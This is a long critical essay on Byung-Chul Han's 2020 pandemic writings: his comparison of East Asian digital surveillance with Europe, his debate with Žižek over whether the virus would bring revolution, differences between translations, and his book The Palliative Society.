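# Byung-Chul Han's pandemic essays on digital surveillance in Asia and Europe

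## The essay of March 2020 and the ideas behind it

Byung-Chul Han is a German philosopher of South Korean origin, known for short, popular books on overwork, digital media and late capitalism. The Nation's author page, *Byung-Chul Han*, lists him as a professor at the University of the Arts in Berlin and quotes El País calling him "the most widely read living German philosopher in the world". In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread through Italy and Spain, he wrote a newspaper essay comparing Europe's handling of the epidemic unfavorably with East Asia's. Han argued that Asian governments were containing the virus with masks and digital surveillance, in which states or companies collect and link personal data to observe people's movements and conduct. In his view, European governments were closing borders to no purpose.

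El País published Han's *La emergencia viral y el mundo de mañana* (2020), "The viral emergency and the world of tomorrow", on 22 March in Alberto Ciria's Spanish translation. Die Welt followed on 23 March with a German text whose title means "We must not leave reason to the virus". By 25 March the Chinese site Pengpai had published a translation, under a headline about why East Asia was controlling the epidemic better than Europe. By the end of the month the essay had also appeared in *Sopa de Wuhan* (2020), by Agamben, Žižek and colleagues. Pablo Amadeo edited the anthology, which collects a month of pandemic writing by fifteen authors.

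### Discipline, achievement and the exception

Much of the essay is hard to follow without knowing the terms Han used in his earlier work, some of which come from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault used "disciplinary society" to mean a society that governs people by confinement, commands and inspection, typically in prisons, barracks and factories. He used "biopolitics" to mean power that manages the bodies and health of a population, for instance through hygiene or vaccination.

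Han thinks rich societies have largely left discipline behind. In *The Burnout Society* (2010), he described an achievement society, in which people exploit themselves in order to perform, without a master to drive them. He also argued that the time had passed for what he calls the immunological paradigm, a social order built on keeping out an enemy or stranger, roughly as a body keeps out germs. According to Church Life Journal's *Roberto Esposito*, Han uses the book's opening pages to urge readers to stop looking for the infection outside, because the real threat is their own desire to reach goals they have set themselves.

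In the pandemic essay Han repeats the thesis and gives it an economic cause. Cold War societies lived behind borders and fences, which slowed down goods and capital. Globalisation cleared these "immune thresholds" away. What endangers people now, he says, is an excess of "positivity": too much performance, production and communication. ("Negativity", in his usage, covers whatever is foreign, resists or hurts.)

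His other coinage is psychopolitics, power that uses data to steer what people think and want. It is the counterpart to Foucault's biopolitics, which acts on the body. *Between Critique and Determinism*, Sánchez Lorda's review of Han's later book *Infocracy*, describes the result as self-exploitation "under the guise of freedom", because nobody forces users to hand anything over. In the March essay, Han expects the two kinds of power to work together. A state that already knows what its citizens search for and buy might one day also monitor their temperature, weight and blood sugar.

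Han also draws on the idea of the state of exception, the suspension of normal law in an emergency. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben has long feared that the exception would become permanent. Han uses Schmitt's sentence almost word for word but names neither Schmitt nor Foucault. He does name Agamben, whose article of 26 February opens the anthology by Agamben and colleagues.

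Agamben had relied on a statement from Italy's national research council that most infections caused mild or moderate symptoms, and on that basis he called the Italian emergency measures frantic and unjustified. He wrote that governments increasingly use exceptional measures as a normal way to rule, and that an epidemic offered the ideal pretext now that terrorism had been exhausted as a justification. His old friend Jean-Luc Nancy replied two days later that the new virus, unlike flu, had no vaccine, and that similar sources put its mortality at thirty times that of flu. Han shares Agamben's fear but says outright that nobody should play down the risk of the virus. He sees the danger in phones and cameras, whereas Agamben had seen it in decrees that shut schools and sealed off towns. Edgar Gili's course reader at the University of Barcelona, *Especial biopolítica en tiempos de coronavirus*,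 places Han's essay after extracts from Foucault and before Agamben's article.

### Why Asia was ahead

Han begins with the case counts of 20 March: 108 in Taiwan, 193 in Hong Kong, 15,320 in Germany and 19,980 in Spain, although the epidemic had reached Germany much later. Per million inhabitants, this is about 5, 26, 185 and 425, so population does not explain the gap. Neither Taiwan nor Korea had ordered people to stay at home or closed shops and restaurants. Chinese and Korean residents of Europe were paying several times the usual fare to fly home, where they felt safer.

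The low infection counts Han cites are from Taiwan and Hong Kong, but most of the surveillance he describes is in China and Korea. He gives no counts for those two, saying only that China has the epidemic fairly well under control and Korea is past the worst. He mentions no digital measures in Hong Kong. So even the essay's own evidence only weakly supports the inference from few infections to effective surveillance.

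Han starts his explanation with culture, writing that Japan, Korea, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore have an "authoritarian mentality" that comes from Confucianism. He says people there are more obedient than Europeans, trust the state more and follow stricter rules in everyday life. He also says collectivism prevails there, though he does not take this to mean that people are less selfish. He argues that because of this culture hardly anyone objects to digital surveillance, so the authorities can link whatever data they like and find infected people quickly. But Han treats trust and obedience as the same thing. Someone who shares her location because she believes the health ministry will use it well has a different motive from someone who shares it because she fears a fine.

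Han describes China at greatest length. He reports a social credit system that takes points from people who cross on a red light, associate with critics of the regime or post critical comments, and gives points to people who buy healthy food online or read loyal newspapers. People with high scores get travel visas or cheap credit, and people with low scores may lose their jobs. He counts 200 million surveillance cameras, many with facial recognition that can detect moles on a face. At Beijing's railway station, he says, a camera takes the temperature of people as they leave, and if someone has a fever, everyone who sat in the same carriage gets a message. Phone and internet companies pass customers' data to the security services and health ministries. In Wuhan, thousands of digital investigation teams use technical data alone to look for possible cases. He also mentions drones that order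 quarantine-breakers back indoors, and speculates that they may drop printed fines.

Han writes that Korea has cameras on every floor and in every office and shop. He describes a "Corona-app" that sounds an alarm when its user approaches a building where an infected person has been. Health ministry staff called "trackers" watch video day and night to complete each infected person's movement profile and find the people they met. This is contact tracing, which investigators can do by interview or, as here, from phone and camera data. The authorities publish the movements of everyone infected, which Han notes may expose secret love affairs. He says less about Taiwan, where the whole population received text messages to find contacts or warn of places infected people had been, and where different data sets were linked early to identify likely cases by their travel. Han cites social networks as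 his source for the drones but names no source for most of his other claims. Whether these claims are accurate is a separate question from how he uses them.

Han argues that data protection makes a digital fight against the virus comparable to Asia's impossible in Europe. European governments close their borders instead, which he considers a desperate and empty display of sovereignty. He finds the ban on foreigners entering absurd because Europe is the one place nobody wants to go, and says it would make more sense to stop Europeans leaving. He thinks closer cooperation within the eurozone would do more good. He then revises Carl Schmitt's definition of sovereignty, suggesting that the sovereign is no longer whoever decides on the exception or closes the frontier, but "perhaps" whoever has the data.

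Han's claim that whoever has the data is sovereign is a good line, but it changes the subject. Schmitt asked who has the authority to suspend the law. Data give their holder the capacity to find people and act on them, which is different from authority. In Han's own Chinese example, the phone companies have the data first, which would make them sovereign, but he plainly means the state that collects the data from them. Trüper (2020), in *Unsouveränität der Pandemie*, took up Schmitt's formula two days after El País published Han's essay and concluded, more bleakly, that the politics of the pandemic is above all a show of power to act in a situation of basic powerlessness. Han had said much the same of Europe's borders, but he made an exception for governments with data.

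The essay also discusses masks at length, and Han calls their contribution to containing the epidemic decisive. In Korea practically everyone wore a mask with a filter, including the president, even at press conferences. Queues formed outside pharmacies, the public judged politicians by how fast they supplied masks, and an app showed which nearby pharmacies had stock. Europeans heard that masks do little. Han calls this nonsense, since doctors would not wear them if it were true. He argues that shutting restaurants achieves little while commuters without masks pack the metro at rush hour and only people with cars can keep their distance. Han also offers a cultural theory about European individualism and the bare face. His practical recommendation, which does not depend on that theory, is that Europe should bring back the mask production it had moved to China.

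The half of the argument about masks is now common sense, and it doesn't depend on Confucian culture or surveillance. Han never tries to estimate how much of Asia's success came from masks and how much from data. If most of it came from masks, the rest of the essay would look quite different.

### Panic as an immune reaction

Han then turns from how governments were coping to why people were so frightened. He observes that the Spanish flu was far deadlier but did less damage to the economy, yet in 2020 Emmanuel Macron was talking of war against an invisible enemy. Han argues that people in 1918 had real enemies on every side and would not have mistaken an illness for one, whereas the societies of 2020 reacted so violently because they had lived for decades without an enemy. With the virus, he writes, "the enemy has returned", and in a panic these societies put the old thresholds back up and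 turned from making war on themselves to fighting something from outside.

Han also attributes the panic over the virus to the shock of reality. He holds that people experience something as real when it resists them, which can hurt. Digital life removes this resistance, since the culture of the "like" has no room for it, and fake news and deepfakes leave people indifferent to what is true. A real virus, rather than a computer virus, therefore came as a shock. For the stock markets, Han gives a separate explanation. Risky central-bank policy had built up a panic that needed only a trigger, so investors were mostly afraid of the markets themselves, and the crash might have come without any epidemic.

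The comparison with 1918 is weak because governments in 2020 deliberately closed much of the economy to keep people apart, so lost output reflects that policy at least as much as fear. Han's explanation also fits the geography poorly. If open borders for capital and a life spent online make a society prone to panic, Korea and Taiwan should have panicked at least as badly as Italy, yet Han describes them as the places people were flying to for safety. He calls the immune reaction "even global", but apart from the markets, his examples are Macron and Europe's borders.

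In 2010, Han said that the immunological paradigm was finished. Ten years later, half of Europe shut its borders within days, which seemed to contradict him. Rather than retract the thesis, he presents the closures as the relapse of a society weakened by having no enemies. If that explanation is accepted, it is hard to think of anything a government could do at its borders that would count against him.

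All this is hard to reconcile with the first part of the essay. Han calls the panic disproportionate but also says twice that Europe is failing, with too few masks and no usable data. He may mean that Europe was taking the wrong measures, such as sealing borders, and neglecting the right ones. That would partly reconcile the two claims and fit his complaint about closed shops and crowded buses, but it would not justify calling the fear itself disproportionate. By his own account, hundreds of people were dying every day in Italy and doctors were taking ventilators from the old to give to the young. People who read such news had reason to be frightened, so their fear can be explained without his theory of missing enemies.

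### A hope that got lost in translation

Han calls China's surveillance apparatus extremely effective against the epidemic and says data protection keeps Europe from matching it. But near the end, in a passage that mainly rejects Slavoj Žižek's forecast of a new communism, he warns that China will sell its "digital police state" as a success. He adds, citing Naomi Klein, that it might even come to the West, since a shock is a good moment to install a new system of government. He hopes it will not reach Europe. If it did, he writes, the state of exception would become normal, as Agamben fears, and the virus would have achieved what Islamic terrorism never quite managed.

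A policy can be both effective and unwelcome. But if surveillance saves lives, more people will die if Europe keeps it out, and Han does not say whether Europe should accept that. He attributes the claim that big data saves lives to the "apologists" of surveillance and puts it in the conditional, yet his own case against Europe depends on a similar claim. He could have avoided this problem by appealing to the masks, which protect people without recording them, but he does not.

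Readers interpreted the essay in opposite ways. Asia Times' *Confucius is winning the Covid-19 war* (2020) describes Han as forcefully declaring the Asian states the victors. An overview of thinkers' responses that the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) carried on 26 March describes him as denouncing totalitarian digital surveillance. David Ownby, a China scholar who translated the Spanish text into English as Han's *Asian countries are managing this crisis better than the West* (2020), found "a mixture of awe and fear" in it, which seems about right.

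Ownby's English translation, though, loses some of Han's fear. In Spanish, the decisive sentence begins with "Ojalá", which expresses the wish that a digital police regime like China's will not come to Europe. The English drops the "not" and turns the wish into a forecast that "perhaps after the shock caused by this virus Europe will install" such a regime. A few lines earlier, the "digital police state" that China can sell abroad becomes a "state digital regime". Someone who knows only this version could fairly conclude that Han expected Chinese methods in Europe and did not much mind.

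The English translation also makes Japan and Korea seem more concerned about data protection than the Spanish text does. In the Spanish, Han writes that hardly anyone talks about it any more, even in liberal states like those two. Ownby, who says he had been learning Spanish for three months, has "some discussion of data protection, but only in liberal countries", which turns Han's strongest examples of indifference into exceptions. Smaller errors also suggest haste: Cold War societies live among "valleys" instead of fences, and Taiwan's linking of data becomes "an algorithm".

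He also suspected that the Spanish and Chinese versions both came from an anonymous English one, and wondered how El País could have printed the essay a day before the German original. That is a guess, and a German manuscript seems the likelier source, since Ciria regularly translates Han's German books. Die Welt's text is behind a paywall, and the closest thing to a check on it is an abridged Arabic version of 22 April, Han's *الهلع الفيروسي وعالم الغد* (2020). Its translator, Badr al-Din Mustafa, cites the German title and address but does not say which language he worked from. The Arabic, like the Spanish, includes the hope ("we hope") that the digital police regime does not reach Europe. Its wording on Japan and Korea falls in between, with weak and ineffectual voices calling for data protection. If Mustafa did use the German, El País's readers may have got a harsher sentence than Die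 Welt's.

Other versions of the essay differ in figures, wording and content. The Portuguese version of 23 March (Han, 2020) gives Germany 19,000 cases instead of 15,320. Another Portuguese text, Han's *O coronavírus de hoje e o mundo de amanhã* (2020), says that Europe cannot fight the virus digitally "thanks to" data protection, where the Spanish has "because of", which makes the obstacle sound slightly like a benefit. The abridged English of Han's *The Virus Era* (2020) keeps the digital police state and the theory of panic but omits the comparison with Asia and the hope for Europe. When the Panamanian journal Tareas reprinted the full Spanish text as Han's *La emergencia viral y el mundo del mañana* (2021), it added an abstract that covers Western individualism, Eastern collectivism and a sovereignty extended to big data but does not mention the police state.

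## The exchange with Žižek over whether the virus would bring revolution

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek draws on Hegel, Marx and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and likes to argue from films. On 27 February 2020, about three weeks before Han's essay, he published *Coronavirus is 'Kill Bill'-esque blow to capitalism* on the website of the Russian broadcaster RT. The title refers to the last scene of Quentin Tarantino's *Kill Bill 2*, in which the heroine strikes five pressure points on Bill's body with her fingertips. Bill can still talk and make his peace with her, but after he takes five steps his heart explodes.

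Žižek is interested in the interval when the victim has already lost but can carry on as usual if he sits still. He applies the image first to China. He reports that some people were speculating that the epidemic would bring down Communist rule there, as Chernobyl had brought down the Soviet Union. On their view, the leadership could go through the motions of quarantine, but any real change, such as trusting the people, would end its rule. Žižek's own opinion, which he calls "much more radical", is that the epidemic is a blow of this kind to global capitalism, "a signal that we cannot go on the way we were".

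The two halves of that sentence are inconsistent, because a person can ignore a signal but will die from a deadly blow whatever he decides. Much of the later quarrel comes from it.

Žižek's proposals were fairly modest. He saw the World Health Organization (WHO) as a first, vague model of global coordination and wanted it to have more executive power. He also wanted a worldwide healthcare network and an organization that could regulate the economy and limit national sovereignty when necessary, as countries had accepted in wartime. He described this as a communism based on trust in people and in science, rather than old-style communism. He borrowed the American critic Fredric Jameson's idea that disaster films have a utopian side, because a common threat makes people's differences look petty. But he found it sad that people need a catastrophe before they will rethink their society.

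### Han's case against a viral revolution

Han answered in the last two paragraphs of his essay. His argument runs roughly like this:

- The virus isolates people. Each of them worries about his own survival, so no strong collective feeling arises.
- People do show solidarity by keeping their distance, but nobody can dream of a more peaceful and just society on the strength of that.
- Shocks do make it easier to install a new system of government, but the new system may well be a worse one. Han relies here on Naomi Klein, the author of *The Shock Doctrine*, who argues that elites use crises to rewrite the rules in their own favor. His examples are Korea and Greece, where neoliberalism followed a crisis.
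- China will come out of the epidemic prouder of its system, with a digital police state to sell.

Han concludes that no virus can make a revolution. Any revolution would have to come from people endowed with reason, who would restrict both "destructive capitalism" and their own limitless mobility to protect the climate and the planet.

The point about shocks partly helps Žižek, since Han concedes in making it that a crisis can change the system. Klein's argument is about who is ready to use a crisis, and trade unions or health ministries could be ready too. The point about isolation is hard to reconcile with the rest of Han's essay. He had just praised Korea, where people scold anyone without a mask, and had noted that even ordinary masks help a lot if the infected wear them. People who wear masks and keep apart are making a collective effort rather than only looking after themselves, though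 this need not lead to a revolution.

### What Žižek had claimed

Han attributes to Žižek the claims that the virus has dealt capitalism a mortal blow, that some obscure communism will follow, and that the Chinese regime might fall. The last attribution is mistaken, since Žižek had reported that claim as other people's speculation. The mistake is easy to make, especially from some versions of the article. In Žižek's *Welcome to the Viral Desert*, an English text that Phil Harris translated from an Italian version of 18 March, the Kill Bill passage no longer mentions the people speculating, and the regime's collapse reads like Žižek's own inference. Han does not say which version he had read.

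Han has a better case on capitalism. Žižek himself used the image of a mortal blow, and he predicted that the virus "will also compel us" to reinvent communism. Other readers understood Žižek much as Han did. Tramullas (2020), who presented the two philosophers as boxers in El Periódico on 24 March, described Žižek as announcing the end of capitalism. Durán Guerra (2020), in *Filosofía de la pandemia*, more cautiously reads the article as describing an opportunity to give capitalism the coup de grâce. The journal Tareas reprinted the piece as *Coronavirus es un golpe al capitalismo al estilo de 'Kill Bill'* (2021), directly before Han's essay, with an abstract that mentioned a possibility of ending capitalism and reinventing "socialism".

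"Opportunity" and "possibility" seem closer to what Žižek meant. He had written that the right answer to such threats was "hard and urgent work" on global coordination, so he didn't expect the virus to do everything by itself. Han overstates Žižek's position on capitalism, though his account has some basis in what Žižek wrote.

### Žižek's reply

Žižek replied within days. Yanke (2020) reported his answer in El Mundo on 27 March, and Žižek gave a longer version, often in the same words, in the last chapter of his short book *Pandemic!* (2020). He names Han and the French philosopher Alain Badiou among the many people who had criticized or even mocked him.

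Žižek starts with Han's idea that the West panicked because it had lived for so long without enemies, and he doubts that the West was ever so open and permissive. He points to the fear of Muslim refugees, visions of ecological catastrophe and the panicky defense of traditional culture against gender theory, and adds that anyone who tells a dirty joke will feel the force of political correctness. The refugees are a good example because Han's theory depends on a Europe without enemies, and much of European politics before 2020 was about keeping foreigners out. Disapproval of a joke has little to do with fear of an enemy, so that example is a poor one.

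Žižek disputes the claim that the virus only isolates people by quoting the French philosopher Catherine Malabou, who wrote that suspending social life is sometimes a way to feel close to all the other isolated people on Earth. He calls this a deeply Christian idea, because a person who feels abandoned by God is in the position of Christ on the cross. A private sense of closeness doesn't answer Han's complaint that distance produces no feeling strong enough to change society, though Malabou may well be right about the feeling.

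Žižek's other argument is about survival. He takes it from the Slovenian philosopher Alenka Zupančič, who had been rereading a Cold War text by the French writer Maurice Blanchot on the fear of nuclear self-destruction. Blanchot argued that people who desperately want to survive need not want to keep everything as it is. He thought that in trying to save humanity they create a new humanity, because only a mortal threat lets them imagine humanity as one. This answers Han, who thinks concern with survival closes politics down. But the analogy is shaky. A nuclear war might kill everyone, whereas the virus was far more dangerous to the old than to the young, as Žižek himself says when he explains why his sons were avoiding him. Decades of living with nuclear weapons have also produced some treaties but no unified humanity.

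Žižek has a better answer in an earlier chapter, although he doesn't direct it at Han. He argues there that global cooperation is in the interest of everyone's survival, which makes it "the only rational egotist thing to do", and says he is not appealing to any idealized solidarity. He gives the example of Benjamin Netanyahu, who offered to coordinate with the Palestinian Authority simply because an infection in one population would spread to the other. If Žižek is right, Han's conclusion can be false even if his premise is true, because people who care only about their own survival may still cooperate.

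But self-interest also gives each government a reason to take what it can before the others do. Žižek's book has evidence of this too, including national bans on exporting medical supplies and press reports that Donald Trump had offered a German company a billion dollars for a vaccine "only for the United States".

### Disaster communism

Žižek then explains that by communism he means what governments were already doing or at least considering, not "an obscure dream", a phrase that apparently picks up Han's adjective. He argues that the state should organize the production of masks, test kits and respirators, take over hotels, and guarantee the newly unemployed a minimum to live on, without leaving any of this to the market. Local communities should help look after the old and the weak, and states should share resources with each other. He calls this "disaster communism", the antidote to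 what Klein had called disaster capitalism.

Žižek's evidence comes from politicians who were not communists. Trump had said he would invoke a law that let him direct private industry, and was considering a $1,000 check for every adult. Boris Johnson had announced the temporary nationalization of Britain's railways. Žižek compared these measures to the "war communism" of 1918 in Soviet Russia because necessity was forcing governments to adopt them. The only alternative he saw was barbarism. Critics had mocked his optimism, as Martin noted in *Will this universal threat give birth to global solidarity*, but Žižek also allowed for a much worse outcome. He most feared a polite kind of barbarism, in which governments let the old die, with regret and on expert advice.

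Žižek's redefinition of communism makes his claim much easier to defend but much less interesting. In The Spectator's *'What I like about coronavirus' by Slavoj Žižek*, he says that by communism he means "simply what the World Health Organization is saying". Han had denied that the virus would defeat capitalism, and a few months of state-directed mask production would not have proved him wrong. The Battleground's *The Communist Influenza*, a favourable review of Žižek's book, says that much of the book goes into "explaining and moderating" the earlier claim. The review also treats the emergency measures as proof of concept for a better order. The measures proved that governments could act this way, but not that anyone would make them continue after the emergency.

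### Who exploits himself?

In *Pandemic!*, Žižek also criticizes *The Burnout Society*, though he calls it a masterpiece. He admits that he takes his summary of the book from Wikipedia. According to that summary, neoliberalism is so stable because it no longer has opposed classes, since each person is both master and slave.

Žižek objects that self-exploitation describes only self-employed, often precarious workers in rich countries. Companies like Apple may organize their own work cooperatively, but people in China or Indonesia still put the products together on assembly lines, where the repetition wears the workers out. Carers and kindergarten workers tire in another way, because their employers pay them to show affection as well as to do the job. He also doesn't accept that a top manager and a freelancer alone at home with a computer are both master and slave in the same sense.

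The epidemic made these differences easy to see. Managers and intellectual workers could stay at home, where they might even find more time to exploit themselves, while other people kept the hospitals, shops and buses running. Han wrote that a two-class society was emerging, in which people with their own cars ran less risk, but he did not develop the idea.

Exhaustion from being one's own boss may still be the typical complaint of Han's readers, and he could reply that he was describing the ideal that rich societies hold up to everyone, not how many people live by it. But Žižek's objection seriously weakens the end of the pandemic essay. If everyone exploits himself, it is hard to see who would carry out Han's human revolution, or against whom. Žižek can at least point to assembly workers and carers who have an employer to confront.

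He also objects, less convincingly, that many constraints come from outside. His examples are a newspaper that wanted a word removed to avoid annoying the Israeli government, and a German city that took back a prize from a novelist who supported a boycott of Israel. Both involve pressure on what writers say, but Han's argument is mainly about work.

### Common ground and the record since

Han and Žižek agree on several points. Both invoke Klein, and both look beyond the epidemic to the climate. Han wants Europe to make its own masks again, and Žižek wants the state to requisition them from hoarders. Han complains of tourists trampling the planet, while Žižek is glad to see Disneyland empty. Their appeals to reason are also similar, since Žižek ends up recommending what Kant called the "public use of reason". They differ over whether an emergency helps. Han thinks fear makes people withdraw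 into themselves, while Žižek thinks it can force them to make decisions they would otherwise put off.

They also differed over surveillance. Han had not said what Europe should do with data instead of copying China, whereas Žižek argued that Europe should prove it can do what China did "in a more transparent and democratic way", with whistleblowers like Julian Assange to expose abuses. He feared failed measures and officials who hid the true figures more than the measures themselves. But he did not explain which data a democratic state should collect or who would check it.

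Han was right that the Chinese regime would survive. The Communist Party outlasted the 2022 protests against its epidemic controls and still governs China, though Žižek had never predicted otherwise. Žižek was right that governments would spend trillions in ways that broke the usual market rules, but they did not keep doing so. Britain, for example, closed its furlough scheme, which paid much of the wages of people who could not work, in September 2021. The WHO has not become the strong body Žižek wanted, and in January 2025 the United States announced that it was leaving. Capitalism has survived, as Han predicted, but his forecast that it would continue "with greater vigor" is too vague to check.

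His remark about tourists is easier to test. According to UN Tourism's *World Tourism Barometer* (2026), international arrivals fell from 1.47 billion in 2019 to about 410 million in 2020 and recovered fully only in 2024. In 2025 they reached 1.52 billion, 4 percent above the pre-pandemic level. Growth then slowed to 1.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Xinhua's *Int'l tourist arrivals rise 1.3 pct during January-September 2026* (2026) reports about 1.2 billion arrivals for that period and links the weak second quarter to disruptions in the Middle East. The tourists came back, so Žižek's statement that "there is no return to normal" looks wrong for travel.

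Foreign visitors returned most slowly to North-East Asia, the region Han had held up as a model. In 2021, it received about 6 percent as many as in 2019, compared with 41 percent for Europe. Arrivals in Asia and the Pacific were still 9 percent below their 2019 level in the first nine months of 2026, which Xinhua attributes to fuel costs, reduced flight capacity and geopolitical tensions.

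## From the return of discipline to The Palliative Society

In April 2020 Han followed the first essay with a shorter one in the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia. Its Portuguese translation is titled *A pandemia e o retorno à sociedade disciplinar* (2020), or "The pandemic and the return to the disciplinary society". Han still says that Asia is beating the virus, but now asks whether Western liberalism can survive it. Over the next year he wrote less about which governments controlled the epidemic best and more about what happens to a society that will do anything to stay alive.

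### Surveillance or shutdown

The April essay begins with airport security, where travelers already put up with humiliating searches because any of them might be a terrorist. Han calls the virus a far more dangerous terror that comes through the air, and he wonders whether Western societies will now permanently treat everyone as a possible carrier. He takes a European precedent from Foucault, the plague measures of the seventeenth century. Officials locked houses from the outside and kept the keys. Residents had to come to the window when an inspector called their names and report their health, and anyone who lied or left faced death.

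Since 2010 Han had argued that discipline was largely a thing of the past. Now he limits this to the West and says that Asian states are still disciplinary societies, despite neoliberalism. He argues that China and Singapore are autocracies, that Korea and Taiwan were autocracies until a few decades ago, and that people raised under such regimes learn to obey. But Spain, Portugal and Greece were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, little more than ten years before Korea and Taiwan began to democratize, and Han doesn't credit southern Europeans with unusual obedience.

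Han ends the essay by asking whether keeping freedom means accepting an uncontrolled epidemic and countless deaths. He had avoided this question in March and doesn't answer it here.

He comes closer to an answer in a longer essay, which TANK magazine extracted from the English edition of *Capitalism and the Death Drive* (2021). It probably dates from the spring of 2020, since Korea's government is still only considering electronic wristbands for people in quarantine. Han reuses the airport, the plague and much of his earlier description of China, and he expects society to become "a permanent security zone". He also adds an argument that the March essay lacked:

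- To stop the virus, a government has to watch individuals.
- A liberal state may not do this, because data protection alone prevents it.
- Its only other option is to shut everything down, at great economic cost.
- The West will soon realize that only unlimited access to the individual can prevent shutdowns, and this will be the end of liberalism.

The dilemma is serious, because a lockdown also restricts freedom, and plenty of liberals would rather share their location than stay indoors for two months. But Han leaves out most of the options. Liberal states had traced the contacts of people with tuberculosis or syphilis for decades, mostly by interview and under medical confidentiality, with far less than unlimited access. He also omits masks, which work without anyone identifying the wearer and whose contribution he had called decisive in March.

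Han also no longer hopes that Europe will be spared a Chinese-style police regime. He now writes that the shock of the pandemic "will ensure" that a digital biopolitics prevails worldwide, although he ends by only asking whether China is Europe's future. He expects this because Western companies already watch everyone. He compares platforms like Facebook to feudal lords who lend people land for free and come back for the harvest, and he sees no reason why this surveillance should not extend to the virus. People might even feel free under such a regime, since it would be looking after their health. But the companies would still have to give their data to a health ministry, and Han himself wrote in March that European data protection was an obstacle to this.

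In an interview with the Spanish news agency EFE, which Filgueira (2021) drew on for an Infobae article, Han approached the subject of his next book. He predicted that survival would become absolute, as if people were in a permanent state of war. He also said that death is not democratic, and that the pursuit of profit had caused many deaths in Europe and the United States.

### A society afraid of pain

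According to Matthes & Seitz Berlin's *The Palliative Society. Pain Today* (2020), the book's German original, *Palliativgesellschaft*, has 87 pages. Polity published Daniel Steuer's English translation in 2021. Most of the book is about pain rather than the pandemic, and its "Survival" chapter takes up about six pages in the Spanish edition.

Han starts from a line in the German writer Ernst Jünger's 1934 essay on pain: "Tell me your relation to pain, and I will tell you who you are." He applies this to whole societies. In the opening chapter of *La sociedad paliativa*, Han (2021) diagnoses algophobia, a general fear of pain that leads people to live under a permanent anesthetic. In his account, even heartbreak has become suspect, and psychology has moved from studying suffering to promoting happiness and optimism.

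Han says politics suffers from the same fear of pain. He calls the claim that there is no alternative a political painkiller, and he thinks the vague political center soothes people in the same way. People give in to the pressure of the system instead of fighting over the better argument. Han sides with the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants a politics that accepts painful confrontations. Palliative politics, in his account, avoids deep reforms because they might hurt, and covers up faults with temporary remedies.

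Han uses the American opioid crisis as an example. In a passage quoted in Omolesky's *Darkening Senses*, he says that drug companies' greed only partly explains the crisis, and that it took "an ideology of permanent well-being" to get these drugs to healthy people on a mass scale. But many people who became addicted had first been prescribed the drugs for real pain, and Purdue Pharma had misled doctors about how addictive its drug was.

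Han uses "pain" to cover a toothache, the end of a love affair, an argument in parliament and a cut in pensions. People may well avoid all four, but fear of one doesn't explain fear of the others. His claim that governments afraid of pain cannot impose painful measures also fits poorly with 2020, when European governments closed schools and shops and accepted the deepest peacetime recession in generations. Han could answer that they feared death even more, but he would then have to give up that claim.

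### Truth and attachment

The middle chapters explain why Han thinks pain is worth having. As in March, he argues that we sense reality through resistance that hurts, and he now adds that a permanent anesthetic makes the world unreal. Pérez Silvestro (2023), in *La sociedad paliativa*, summarizes Han's stronger claim that pain is a criterion of truth because every truth is painful. In Han's account, people who have gone numb need violent stimuli to feel anything, and he suggests this may be one reason for the increase in self-harm.

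Taken literally, Han's claim about truth is false, since a negative test result can be true and come as a great relief. His point about learning is better. People find out some things only by being wrong and losing something as a result.

Han is most persuasive on love. Kugelmann (2023), a psychologist at the University of Dallas, shows how Han uses the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to describe a "pain toward the other", an openness to being hurt by what happens to someone else. Loving a person means depending on somebody who can leave or die, so anyone determined never to be hurt would have to do without such attachments. This seems like common sense, and it would be just as true without neoliberalism.

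### Life reduced to survival

The pandemic enters the book through the idea of a survival society, one that puts staying alive above everything that makes life worth living. Han never sets the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People who fear pain above all want a life without disturbance, and they leave their suffering to medicine.
2. Medicine treats life as a biological process to be optimized, so health becomes the highest value and nobody asks what a good life would be.
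3. When a deadly virus arrives, people who value nothing above health will give up everything else to stay alive.
4. But company, worship, pleasure and freedom are what make life worth living.
5. So people preserve their lives by emptying them. In Han's phrase, they are "too alive to die, and too dead to live".

The argument that fear of pain leads people to cling to life is weaker than it looks, because someone who dreaded pain above everything might well prefer a shorter life. Palliative medicine, which gives the book its title, relieves pain without trying to prolong life, and patients who choose it often give up treatments that might have helped them live longer.

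Han is right that company and worship matter more to many people than a few extra years, but people can give something up for a while and still value it. A woman who skips choir practice for a winter so that she can sing for another twenty years still cares about singing. Many people also stayed at home to help someone else survive, usually a parent or grandparent. Žižek had argued that the effort to survive can itself push people to change society.

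The argument is strongest for people who did not have long to live. A nursing home resident with two months to live could not postpone his daughter's visits until spring, and a ban on visitors may have protected very little that he still wanted.

Sisto (2021), in *Byung-Chul-Han. La società senza dolore*, objects that putting survival first is not modern, as the history of plagues shows. Han's own April essay supports this objection. Seventeenth-century Europeans had plenty of faith and stories about the good life, but they still locked the sick in their houses on pain of death.

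### How far Han follows Agamben

Han writes that people accept even radical limits on basic rights without discussion and comply willingly with a state of exception that "reduces life to bare life". Bare life is Agamben's term for the biological fact of being alive, as opposed to a life with a biography and a place in a community. Sisto and the Norwegian paper Ny Tid read the book as close to Agamben, and its vocabulary is certainly close to his.

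Agamben holds governments responsible, saying they were using the epidemic as a pretext. Han argues in his book that people shut themselves in voluntarily, much as they exploit themselves without a master.

The book goes further on surveillance than the March essay. Han expects a quarantine society and then a biopolitical surveillance regime, which he says will end liberalism. In April, he had written that Europeans would strongly reject the radical measures that Asians accepted. In the book, "we" accept everything without resistance, so Europeans now have the obedience that was supposed to set Asia apart. But Europeans did debate the limits. In April 2020, for instance, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that authorities could not ban demonstrations or worship without considering exceptions.

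### What the reviewers made of it

The Nation's *The Limits of Understanding the Pandemic Philosophically* objects that Han ignores the material consequences of Covid-19. He compares the home office to the labor camps of despotic regimes but, according to the review, never mentions the people who had to keep going to work and fell ill as a result. The criticism seems fair to the book but less fair to Han, who had discussed unequal deaths in the EFE interview and a two-class society in March. The review also points out that the wish to survive often set workers against employers who wanted them back. If so, the concern with survival that Han finds deadening gave some people a reason to strike.

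The review calls Han's forecast of a surveillance regime hyperbolic, because the United States could not even have a serious discussion of vaccine passports. Omolesky, writing in the conservative American Spectator, thought events were proving him right, and pointed to Austria's plan to make vaccination compulsory. Austria suspended that law in March 2022, before fining anyone, and repealed it that summer.

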